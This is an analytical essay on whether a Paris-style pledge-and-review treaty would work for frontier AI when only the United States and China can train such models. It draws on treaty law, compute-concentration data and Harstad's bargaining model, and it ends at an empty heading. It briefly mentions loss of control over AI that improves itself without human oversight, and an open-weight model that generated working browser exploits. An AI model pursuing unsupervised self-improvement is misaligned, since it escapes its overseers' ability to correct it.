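# Would a Paris-style pledge system suit AI when few states can train frontier models?

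## How pledge-and-review works and why it was built for nearly two hundred states

Pledge-and-review is a treaty design in which each party sets its own commitment, reports on it and submits to a review, with no penalty for falling short. The best-known example is the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which more than 190 parties write their own climate pledges. Several writers have since proposed the same design for artificial intelligence. Every state emits greenhouse gases, but only a few, called the capable states here, have a developer on their territory that can train a frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. Training one takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing power that specialized chips supply, and far more of it than most states have. What would a design made for almost every state achieve when only a few have this capability?

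Whether a Paris-style system would suit AI depends on which part of the design is meant, because the Paris Agreement combines three features that can exist separately. The first is universal participation, meaning that the agreement is open to all states and aimed at all of them, whatever their share in the problem. The second is that each party decides what to promise, and the third is that outsiders review what each party reports. Negotiators could keep any one of these and drop the rest, so evidence for one feature is often not evidence for the others. For example, five states could form a closed club and write their own pledges, or a treaty open to everyone could contain jointly negotiated limits.

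### The Paris cycle

The treaty text, UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, sets out a cycle that repeats every five years. (The UNFCCC is the United Nations climate convention of 1992, to which Paris belongs.)

1. Each party writes a nationally determined contribution, the climate pledge that it sets for itself, and the secretariat records it in a public registry. The party has to supply enough information for others to understand the pledge.
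2. The party reports. It owes an inventory of its emissions and removals of greenhouse gases, plus whatever others need to track its progress towards the pledge.
3. Technical experts review the report. They consider whether the party has implemented and achieved its pledge, identify areas for improvement and check the information against common guidelines. The party also takes part in a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress" with other governments.
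4. All parties together hold a global stocktake of their collective progress, the first in 2023 and then one every five years.
5. Each party writes its next pledge in the light of the stocktake. The new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the old one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition".

No formal step in the cycle involves telling a particular government that its pledge is too weak. The experts' tasks, as listed in the treaty, do not include judging whether a pledge was ambitious enough, so a state that promises very little and delivers it can get a good review. The stocktake assesses adequacy only for all parties together. The first one found that they were "not yet collectively on track" and that the 1.5°C goal required global emissions cuts of 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, against 2019 levels. It did not specify how much each state should cut.

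A state that misses a pledge also has little to fear. The treaty's compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and a party that has been in for three years can leave on one year's notice. Any force the cycle has must therefore come from outside these rules. Falkner (2016) argues that pledge-and-review and the later "ratchet", the step up from one pledge to the next, will have to mobilize international and domestic pressure if Paris is to make a difference.

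### Which parts are law

The Paris Agreement is only partly voluntary, though commentators often call it voluntary. In *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, the international lawyer Daniel Bodansky (2016) examined it provision by provision, looking mainly at the verbs: "shall" usually creates an obligation, "should" a recommendation. On this reading, Paris is a treaty with a binding procedure, under which every party must prepare a pledge, renew it every five years, account for it and report on it, but no party has a legal duty to achieve what it pledged.

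That gap was deliberate. Countries could not have agreed to a duty to "achieve" the pledges, because it would have given the pledges the same standing as the Kyoto Protocol's targets, which the United States, China and India had already rejected. The European Union tried for a duty to "implement" them instead, but the United States refused that too, partly because its negotiators wanted obligations that the President could accept without a new Senate vote. The last issue in Paris was a "shall" that had slipped into the article on rich countries' economy-wide targets in place of the intended "should". Bodansky doubts that a binding duty would clearly have helped. It might have made governments try harder, or led them to pledge less or stay out, and empirical studies had not settled which.

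In a unanimous advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice rejected the idea that states have unlimited discretion over their pledges. According to Just Security, the United States and Kuwait had argued that nobody may review the content of a pledge. The court read "highest possible ambition" as a standard and said that each successive pledge must be more demanding and that all pledges together must be capable of meeting the 1.5°C goal. It also read the duty to pursue domestic measures as falling on each state individually, whereas Bodansky had thought it arguably collective. The duty requires states to make their best efforts but not to guarantee the result.

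The opinion also casts some doubt on an older view, in *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement*, that a party may lawfully lower its existing pledge. But the Court's passages on progression concern successive pledges, so a party could still argue that it may lower a pledge mid-term. The Court's standard sets a legal minimum for pledges that states write themselves, although an advisory opinion does not bind them. The treaty also gives no body the job of measuring an individual pledge against that standard, and the pledge cycle has no step for enforcing it.

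### From Geneva to Paris

Pledge-and-review is older than any of the climate treaties. In June 1991, while negotiators in Geneva were drafting the 1992 convention, Japan circulated an informal paper on a "pledge and review process", as UNFCCC's *Set of informal papers provided by delegations* (1991) records. The proposal was meant to bridge a split between the White House, which wanted no commitments, and most other industrialized countries, which wanted binding targets with dates. According to an account reprinted in All Our Yesterdays' *June 23, 1991* (2025), states would have signed a convention free of commitments, pledged what they could and agreed to review the pledges later.

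The 1992 convention set a non-binding aim for developed countries. In Berlin in 1995, the parties decided to negotiate a protocol, and in 1996 a large majority called for legally binding targets, which the 1997 Kyoto Protocol included. Pledge-and-review returned in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord. Milkoreit recounts in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* that negotiators "forcefully rejected" it. Yet within a year they had written the Copenhagen arrangement into the formal UN process at Cancún, and by 2015 it was the core of a treaty. Milkoreit attributes the turnaround partly to American domestic politics, which limited what any agreement with the United States could contain.

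All Our Yesterdays concludes more harshly that a design with this history was "always going to fail" and that people knew it in 1991. Rising emissions are weak evidence for this claim, since emissions also rose while Kyoto's binding targets were in force.

Kyoto is the standard foil for Paris, and the two differ in several ways at once.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who has an emissions commitment | 37 developed and transition states, plus the European Union | Every party, more than 190 |
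| Who writes it | The parties jointly, in negotiation | Each party for itself |
| What it demands | In the first period, 2008 to 2012, an average cut of 5% below 1990 levels | Whatever the party pledges |
| Is the result binding? | Yes | No |
| Body for non-compliance | A compliance system with an enforcement branch | A non-punitive committee |

In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, the economist Bård Harstad (2021) likens the Kyoto talks to trade negotiations, in which countries compared contributions and made conditional offers. By the time the protocol took effect, its targets covered countries with about a quarter of global emissions.

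Kyoto and Paris differ in how many of their members made commitments, not in membership itself. China joined Kyoto but had no target there, because the Berlin decision had exempted developing countries from new cuts. The number of states with commitments rose from 37 under Kyoto to more than 190 under Paris after two changes. Paris dropped the exemption, and it let each state write its own promise. Self-set pledges can't be credited with the whole increase, because it includes states that Kyoto had never asked for a target. The states that did have Kyoto targets offer better evidence for self-set pledges.

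### Why the climate negotiators wanted everyone

The fullest account of the reasons is *Paris*, by the political scientist Robert Keohane and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer (2016). *Paris* points out that for almost every country, its own future emissions add only negligibly to the harm it will suffer from climate change. Each is therefore tempted to free-ride, enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without exercising any. Members of a trade treaty can respond to a cheat by withdrawing market access, but nobody can withdraw a stable climate from one country and leave it in place for the rest. A ton of carbon dioxide also does the same damage wherever it enters the air, so emissions outside the treaty count as much as those inside.

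Production can also move, because a limit on emissions raises costs for a steel mill or a cement works. Its owner may find it cheaper to expand in a country that has no limit, moving the emissions there too. China and India grew rapidly after the Berlin decision, without any cap. Keohane and Oppenheimer judged that Kyoto managed a "perverse double trick" by imposing burdens that wealthy democracies could not sustain politically and leaving unconstrained the fast-growing emitters that competed with them in trade. That exemption became a key reason the United States was reluctant to ratify.

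States also resisted targets set through international bargaining with little domestic input. The United States never ratified Kyoto. Australia took ten years to do so, despite a generous allotment. Russia held out for favors on unrelated matters once the treaty needed its ratification to take effect, and Canada missed its target badly and then withdrew. All four had targets, so their conduct is better evidence of this resistance than the overall head count, although the American case is less clear because of the grievance about China.

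Paris reversed the incentives by letting each state submit a pledge in whatever format and detail it liked, which made refusing to submit one more embarrassing than submitting a weak one. By mid-December 2015 the secretariat had 160 submissions covering 187 countries, which together produced 95% of global emissions. But this flexibility also allowed pledges to be vague. Some were specific and ambitious, while others came close to business as usual; Keohane and Oppenheimer single out Russia's as neither ambitious nor specific. The negotiators did not address the most contentious question, how to share out the total burden.

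Pledge-and-review was also built for broad participation because of how the UN climate convention makes decisions. Its members never agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus, and at Copenhagen a handful of states, none of them a major emitter, blocked the final document. Rich countries therefore needed the consent of small, poor ones whose emissions hardly mattered. States that negotiated over AI in a forum with different rules would not have this reason to include every state.

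### The proposals for AI

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 plans for international AI bodies into seven institutional models. It puts large treaty conferences, like the one on climate, in the same model as clubs such as the G7, which can often set policy faster because their members are already somewhat aligned. A few writers argue specifically for the Paris model.

Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, has made the most specific case for a Paris-style agreement on AI. Her article *What AI Governance Demands* (Project Syndicate, July 13, 2026), reprinted in Pearls and Irritations as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, praises Paris for its voluntary commitments, mutual pressure, regular updates, reliable measurement and broad participation. Her "AI Paris Agreement" would have common definitions for frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory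 incident reporting and shared evaluation standards. It would also include protection of model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model), rules for deployment in sensitive sectors and independent testing of the riskiest systems. Technical and political bodies would regularly review and strengthen these measures, and the political bodies would be "capable of imposing consequences when commitments are ignored".

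Very little of that list is in the Paris design. Palacio keeps the open membership because the framework's legitimacy depends, in Palacio's view, on including middle powers and developing economies as well as the states at the frontier. Palacio also keeps the review but makes it much tougher, borrowing from nuclear non-proliferation the idea that testing, limits and verification must be added where trust is weak. States would mostly lose the freedom to set their own pledges, since they would face common thresholds and mandatory reports that parties to Paris do not. If such an agreement worked, it might be because of the elements taken from non-proliferation.

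Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, an essay last updated in February 2025, stays closer to the Paris model and is more tentative. It attributes Paris's wide membership to the autonomy it gives states, and Kyoto's troubles to strict collective targets. It concedes that governments can under-commit and may go easy on others to avoid drawing attention to their own failures. It also concedes that China and the United States may have less political will to restrain themselves on AI than on climate, so the biggest contributors to the risk could stay outside, as happened with Kyoto. Most experts who compare the two fields, it acknowledges, would prefer a monitoring body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science, to a treaty. The essay still argues that a wide agreement "could symbolize the possibility of diplomacy", which is perhaps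 a real benefit but a modest one.

*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, a 2026 abstract hosted by the National University of Singapore, cites a finding from the literature that imposed goals do not widen participation and that complete freedom to set one's own goals does not produce results. It proposes combining voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared global goals. States would phase in this system, with separate arrangements for different domains of AI, allowances for developing countries and technical assistance. Under this proposal, universal participation serves equitable development, which a state can share in without training a frontier model.

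Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same climate history. Perlo calls the Paris Agreement a "meager pact" that took 21 years of conferences, and wants governments to start work on binding, enforceable AI agreements now. Perlo also states outright the main difference between climate and AI, which is that climate has no direct parallel to the concentration of advanced compute in a few nations. India, Russia or Brazil seem unlikely ever to dominate AI the way they contribute to emissions.

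Neither Palacio nor the Harvard International Review essay discusses what a state without a frontier developer would pledge. Under Paris, even a small emitter has emissions of its own to cut. Any government could adopt incident reporting and deployment rules from Palacio's list, but the list's other items, protecting the weights of frontier models and opening the models to independent tests before release, would fall almost entirely on the states that can train them.

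## Which states and firms can train frontier models, and for how long

At the end of 2026, the two states that can train frontier models are the United States and China. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, where Meta, Amazon and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the developer of Grok) also train large models. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi.

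Whether China counts depends a little on how one reads "at or near" in the definition of a frontier model, but there is a good case for including it. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55 in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both had 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was higher, at 58. Other Chinese firms also have competitive models. In a May 2026 table from the research group Epoch AI, the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within two points of one another. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) also lists recent models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek among those Kimi had just overtaken.

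### Chips located, chips owned, chips used

People who say that AI is concentrated may be talking about chips or about models, and the chips can be counted in several ways.

One way to compare countries' AI compute is by where the chips end up. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production figures that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

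Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 25%, the equivalent of some 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, while all Chinese companies together held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The 71% measures ownership by these five companies, whereas the 72% measures compute located in the United States, so a data center that Google owns in Europe is included only in the 71%, and one that SpaceX owns in Tennessee only in the 72%.

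Owning chips is also different from training models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, largely from the companies just named. Google and Meta own enormous fleets but need much of them for cloud customers or for recommending posts and advertisements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates what each developer actually had at its disposal in December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

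| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges overlap too much to tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that all five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to running open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), and to other kinds of AI, such as those used in biology or robotics.

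Compute looks most concentrated when it is measured by models rather than chips. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* (Poleg) adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. This measure bears most directly on who can train a frontier model, but it has the least data behind it. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, and Epoch AI's May table has no estimate for most of the leading American models from 2026.

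The two figures for China, 10% and 5%, cover different periods, and one counts chips by location while the other counts them by owner. The ownership figure also leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate make up about a third of China's compute and could account for most of the gap. Chinese developers also rent compute abroad, which the location data assign to the host country and the ownership data to the chips' owner. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes this rented compute too. China's developers therefore have more compute than either share suggests. The US Federal Reserve (2026), which instead uses data on computing clusters, treats its Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little information about China's infrastructure is public.

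### How concentrated is that, compared with emissions?

Economists often measure a market's concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score.

For AI compute by location, the two known shares give

72² + 10² = 5,184 + 100 = 5,284,

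which corresponds to 1.9 equal actors. The other states hardly matter to this sum. They share the remaining 18%, and if none of them has more than China's 10%, they add at most 180.

The European Commission's emissions database, EDGAR, allows the same calculation for greenhouse gases. In 2024 China emitted about 29% of the world total, the United States 11%, India 8% and Russia 5%. The squares of these shares add up to about 1,050. No other state emitted more than about 2.5%, so the rest add at most about 120. The index for emissions is therefore between 1,050 and 1,170, about the same as if nine states emitted equal amounts.

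By this measure, AI compute is about five times as concentrated as emissions. Emissions are also concentrated, since four states produce more than half of them, and the emissions index is about twenty times the roughly 53 it would be if 190 states had equal shares. Most parties to the Paris negotiations therefore accounted for little of the problem. The imbalance is greater in AI. The United States and China together have 82% of the compute, whereas at least sixteen states are needed to account for 82% of emissions.

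The United States is far ahead of China in compute, even though the score is equivalent to "1.9 equal actors". The American share alone contributes more to that score than the 5,000 that two equal halves would produce together. Judged only by chips, the United States is the one AI power and China is a distant second, with a seventh of the American total. Yet China's models are a few months behind. A state's share of compute is therefore a rather poor guide to whether it can train a frontier model, and a small share need not prevent it from doing so.

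By the same index, AI compute is at least as concentrated by owner as emissions are by state, though possibly only slightly more so. Google's 25% and the roughly 10% that Epoch AI attributes to Meta leave 36% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If those three split it equally, which gives the lowest possible score, the five companies add up to 625 + 100 + 432, or about 1,160. All five have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government has legal authority over most of the world's AI chips, whereas no government has such authority over most of the world's emissions.

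### How fast a given level spreads

All of this describes one moment. How long the concentration will last depends on whether "capability" means reaching a fixed level, such as that of the best model of January 2026, or leading the field.

Open-weight models are the fastest way for a given level of capability to spread, since a state can download one instead of training its own. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's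 Ergo, was about six months behind.

Earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026.

The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a 17-benchmark comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. If so, three months understates the lag, which may be closer to six months to a year for difficult practical work.

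These comparisons also leave out companies' unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology press article, reports scores on Anthropic's internal capability index that the company published in December: 174.6 for Fable 5.1; 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model; and 186.3 for an unreleased model from November. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly level with Fable 5.1, it is more than twice as far behind Anthropic's strongest model as it is behind the company's strongest public one.

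Even so, a one-year lag would be short for a treaty, since treaties often take longer than that to negotiate. Once a model has reached a given level of capability, using that capability also quickly gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier models of a year or less earlier.

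These are the costs of running a model, so they are weak evidence of who could train one. The best evidence on training is Epoch AI's May table, which lists capability scores alongside estimates of training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150 and took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148, within the margin of error, with an eleventh of the compute. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 20 points higher than the original GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. Followers have some advantages, because they know the result is achievable, can read what others have published, and can train on a stronger model's answers, which is known as distillation.

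### Kaplan's figures on training compute

Some of the leaders' own models also needed less compute than outsiders had assumed. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Kaplan argued that training compute had become a poor measure of capability because algorithms had improved so much. He also published the company's record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, in response to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that developers use this measure to agree on when to slow down.

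An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of sixty times that many. The 18% of AI compute outside the United States and China is equivalent to more than 3 million H100s, enough for over a hundred such runs at once.

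A lack of chips for a single training run can't explain why other states haven't reached the frontier. The compute a run uses also affects who counts as a frontier developer under laws that set a compute threshold. California and New York both set theirs at 10²⁶ operations, as 机器之心 points out, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵.

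Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, but the exceptions may be the strongest, so it doesn't follow that anyone with 29,000 chips can now lead. Vladimir Nesov makes this point in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that called the news very bad for agreements based on monitoring compute. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, the Mythos and Fable series, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without contradicting the statement.

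The more important reason is that the final run is only a small part of the work. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent most of its research compute in 2024 on experiments rather than final training runs. A leader has to pay for failed attempts, many of which a follower can skip.

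### What it costs to stay in front

The cost of staying at the frontier has risen steeply. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has been tripling every year, and its president has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

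The total supply of AI computing power has grown more slowly than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). If the two companies keep growing faster than the rest of the industry, their share of the world's compute will rise. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

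That cannot go on for long. World spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI doubts that it can keep doubling unless AI speeds up economic growth. Once the leaders have absorbed most of the available compute, they can expand only as fast as chip production grows. Slower growth among the leaders might let followers catch up, but by then the leaders would own or rent most of the compute that followers need.

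Chinese developers have less money and far fewer chips. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. American export controls restrict their purchases of the best chips, and domestic production is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

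The effect of the shortage so far is harder to judge. It did not stop Moonshot from coming second on a general index in October 2026. It may explain why Chinese developers have followed closely without taking a lasting lead, but their smaller revenues could explain that equally well. If the gap in compute widens, as Epoch AI expects, China's position at the frontier looks less secure than that of the United States. A third state would need both the money and the chips, and there is no sign yet of one finding them. On present trends, the number of capable states seems more likely to stay at two or fall to one than to reach five in the next few years. More efficient algorithms are the main development that could change this forecast.

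More states will be able to use a model as good as today's best, probably almost all of them within a year or so. This won't make any of them able to train frontier models, because the frontier will have advanced by then.

### Which of the two matters for which risk

For misuse, a model's fixed level of capability matters most. A model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen is just as dangerous two years later, when it is far from the frontier. It may even become more dangerous with age, because more people can afford to run it. In cybersecurity, attackers already don't need access to a leading model. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, the open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each. A lead does help defenders against such attacks, because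 owners of a better model can look for vulnerabilities first, and a lead of six or seven months gives them some time to fix what they find.

An agreement between the United States and China could delay the first appearance of such a capability and stop developers from releasing the weights of models that have it. A small agreement is attractive because few states and firms would have the capability at first, but that would last only months for any particular capability unless the parties also slowed its spread.

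Being at the frontier matters more for two other risks. One is that developers lose control of a system more capable than any tested before. The other is that a state uses a large lead to gain a military or economic advantage over its rivals. Only frontier developers, of which there are about half a dozen in two states, can cause either of these first. Kaplan's concern is of this kind. He writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", where recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI.

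The line between the two groups is not fixed. If AI becomes able to run AI research by itself at some level of capability, the leaders would reach that level first. Followers would reach it later, with less compute, and the danger would then spread to them, as other dangers do. backslashN and Nesov disagree about how much later that would be. According to backslashN, clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be large enough, or may be already. Nesov answers that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained Fable 5 with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since have cut the requirement to a third, so a model of that level would still need 10²⁶ operations and a better one would need more. Neither has the figures to settle the disagreement, because Anthropic has not published the training compute of its largest models.

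## Why wide membership goes with shallow pledges, and what changes when few states matter

The Paris Agreement attracted almost every state, partly because governments could join it with weak pledges. In a model by the economist Bård Harstad, the less an agreement requires of a country, the less that country gains by staying out. If we rerun the model with the few states that can train frontier models instead of the many that emit greenhouse gases, most of the case for self-set pledges disappears.

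### Harstad's model of Kyoto and Paris

Harstad published the model in *The Economic Journal* in 2023. The countries in it cut emissions and invest in green technology over many periods, but they bargain only over the cuts. The climate economics ends up in two constants: α, the benefit a country gets from each unit that another country contributes, and β, which sets how steeply the cost of contributing rises. Compared with having no agreement, each member's payoff is

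α × (sum of the other members' contributions) − (β/2) × (own contribution)²,

plus a constant for what later rounds of pledges will bring. A contribution here is only what a country does beyond its own interest, since it would make any cut that pays for itself without a treaty. So the contribution measures depth, meaning how far a commitment moves a party from what it would have done without the agreement.

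In the model, Kyoto and Paris differ only in w, the weight each country gives to other members' interests relative to its own in its commitment. Harstad treats the Kyoto targets as the textbook outcome of bargaining among equals, in which each country contributes what is best for the whole group, so w = 1. Under Paris, each country writes its own pledge and can give the others less weight, so w is below 1. At w = 0, a country would do only what it would have done without an agreement.

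A country raises its commitment until the cost of one more unit, βx, equals the weighted benefit to the n − 1 other members, w(n − 1)α. Each member therefore contributes

x = w(n − 1)α/β.

If membership stays the same, a lower w makes every member contribute less and leaves them all worse off. This agrees with critics of Paris such as the economists Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, who called pledge-and-review "completely inadequate".

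The conclusion reverses when countries can choose whether to join. A member that leaves saves the cost of its own contribution. It also loses something, because each remaining member now has one country fewer to care about and cuts its contribution by wα/β. In units of α²/β, the loss is w(n − 1) and the saving is w²(n − 1)²/2. The saving grows with the square of n − 1, so in a large enough group it overtakes the loss. At w = 1 a member of a group of four would save 4.5 and lose 3, and so would leave. In a group of three it would save 2 and lose 2. In general, staying is at least as good as leaving when

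n ≤ 1 + 2/w,

and the stable number of members is the whole part of the right-hand side. That gives three members at w = 1, 21 at w = 0.1 and 195 at w = 1/97.

Harstad calculated the weight of 1/97 rather than measuring it. He solved for the value that makes the model produce an agreement of 195 countries, the number that had pledged under Paris, so the model did not predict the size of the agreement.

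More surprisingly, members of the larger group don't contribute less. At the stable size, w(n − 1) is always about 2, so each member of a group of 21 contributes as much as each member of a group of three, and the total is seven times as large. Harstad suggests this might help explain why rich countries' first Paris pledges were substantial, ranging from cuts of 25–30% for Russia to 40% for Norway and the European Union. But the percentages are weak evidence because each country chose its own baseline, so they don't measure how far a pledge departs from what the country would have done anyway.

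To explain why governments chose Kyoto first if wide, shallow agreements are so much better, Harstad argues that some countries will take part whatever the procedure. The more of these committed countries there are, the less they need shallow pledges to attract others. With w at 1 for Kyoto and 1/97 for Paris, the committed countries prefer Paris if there are 28 or fewer of them. Kyoto started with 37 countries that had targets, and seven countries later declined to take on new ones. Meanwhile, several developing countries' economies had grown enough for their emissions to matter, so there were more countries worth attracting.

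The model also explains why both treaties have five-year periods and why only Kyoto's targets were binding. But it has several adjustable quantities and only two treaties to explain, so fitting both is a weak test. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, concedes that two data points are too few for a satisfactory understanding and gives this as his reason for relying on theory. The model is more useful for working out what follows if its assumptions hold.

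### Why a self-set pledge gives others any weight at all

An early version of Harstad's theory explains why a government that is free to promise anything would pledge more than it already plans to do. In the model, all parties announce their pledges simultaneously, and each then decides whether to accept the whole set. If any party refuses, everyone waits and the process starts again.

If every party knew exactly how much the others disliked delay, each could trim its pledge slightly without provoking a refusal. All of them could do this from any starting point, so the pledges would fall to business as usual. When the parties are unsure of one another's patience, a party that makes a low pledge risks having a patient party refuse it and wait for a better offer, so each pledges a little more. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about that uncertainty, w is between zero and one half.

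States thus make the extra effort because they fear a refusal. This threat is weak under Paris. A state that dislikes another's pledge can decline to ratify the agreement or can withdraw from it, but no step in the cycle lets it reject the pledge itself. A pledge system for AI that copied the cycle exactly would have the same weakness.

### The same model with two or three states

Putting the formula for x into the payoff gives each member

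(n − 1)² × w × (1 − w/2),

in units of α²/β. Harstad wrote about climate and does not discuss AI, but the model does include a ceiling on membership, which he says can stand for "the number of countries that are of significance". Applying it to frontier AI means lowering that ceiling to the number of states whose restraint would make a difference. The weight of 0.1 in this table is only an illustration.

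| Agreement | Weight w | Contributors | Each contributes | Total | Payoff per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, three states | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Shallow, wide | 0.1 | 21 | 2 | 42 | 38 |
| Shallow, but only three can contribute | 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Deep, two states | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Shallow, two states | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.095 |

(Contributions are in units of α/β.)

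In this model, the whole advantage of pledge-and-review comes from the contributors it adds. Moving from a deep agreement to a shallow one raises a member's payoff from 2 to 38 if membership grows from 3 to 21. If only three states can contribute, the same move cuts the payoff from 2 to 0.38. A deep agreement among three states is already stable, so making it shallower adds no members and only reduces what the existing ones do. Signatures from 190 other governments would not help unless those governments had something to contribute.

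At the end of 2026 there are two capable states, and the comparison for two is just as lopsided, with 0.5 for a deep agreement and 0.095 for a shallow one. A deep agreement between two is also more secure than one among three. With three members, each does exactly as well by leaving as by staying, because the other two would continue without it. If one of two leaves, there is no agreement left for it to free-ride on. But a stable agreement may never form. Harstad points out that having no agreement is also an equilibrium, since no country gains by starting one alone.

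At w = 0.1, a member is better off under shallow pledges with six contributors than in a deep agreement of three. But the six would contribute only 3 units in total, compared with 6 from the deep three. The members gain because more of them share a smaller burden, while everyone outside gets less protection. Shallow pledges produce a total above 6 only with nine or more contributors, so nine is the more relevant threshold if the purpose is to reduce a danger to the whole world. Harstad finds the same conflict of interest in the climate version, where the committed countries want to switch to pledge-and-review sooner than is best for the world.

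If we count developers instead of states, about half a dozen lead the field. A shallow pledge among six firms might therefore be slightly better for the firms than a deep one among three, but worse for everyone else. Governments can avoid this problem because each can set rules for all the developers on its territory.

The number of states that can contribute also depends on what they promise. Only two states can restrain the training of frontier models, but nearly every state can police the misuse of a model that anyone can download. Many states could therefore join an agreement on misuse, and the theoretical argument for wide, shallow agreements would largely apply again.

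### What the model leaves out

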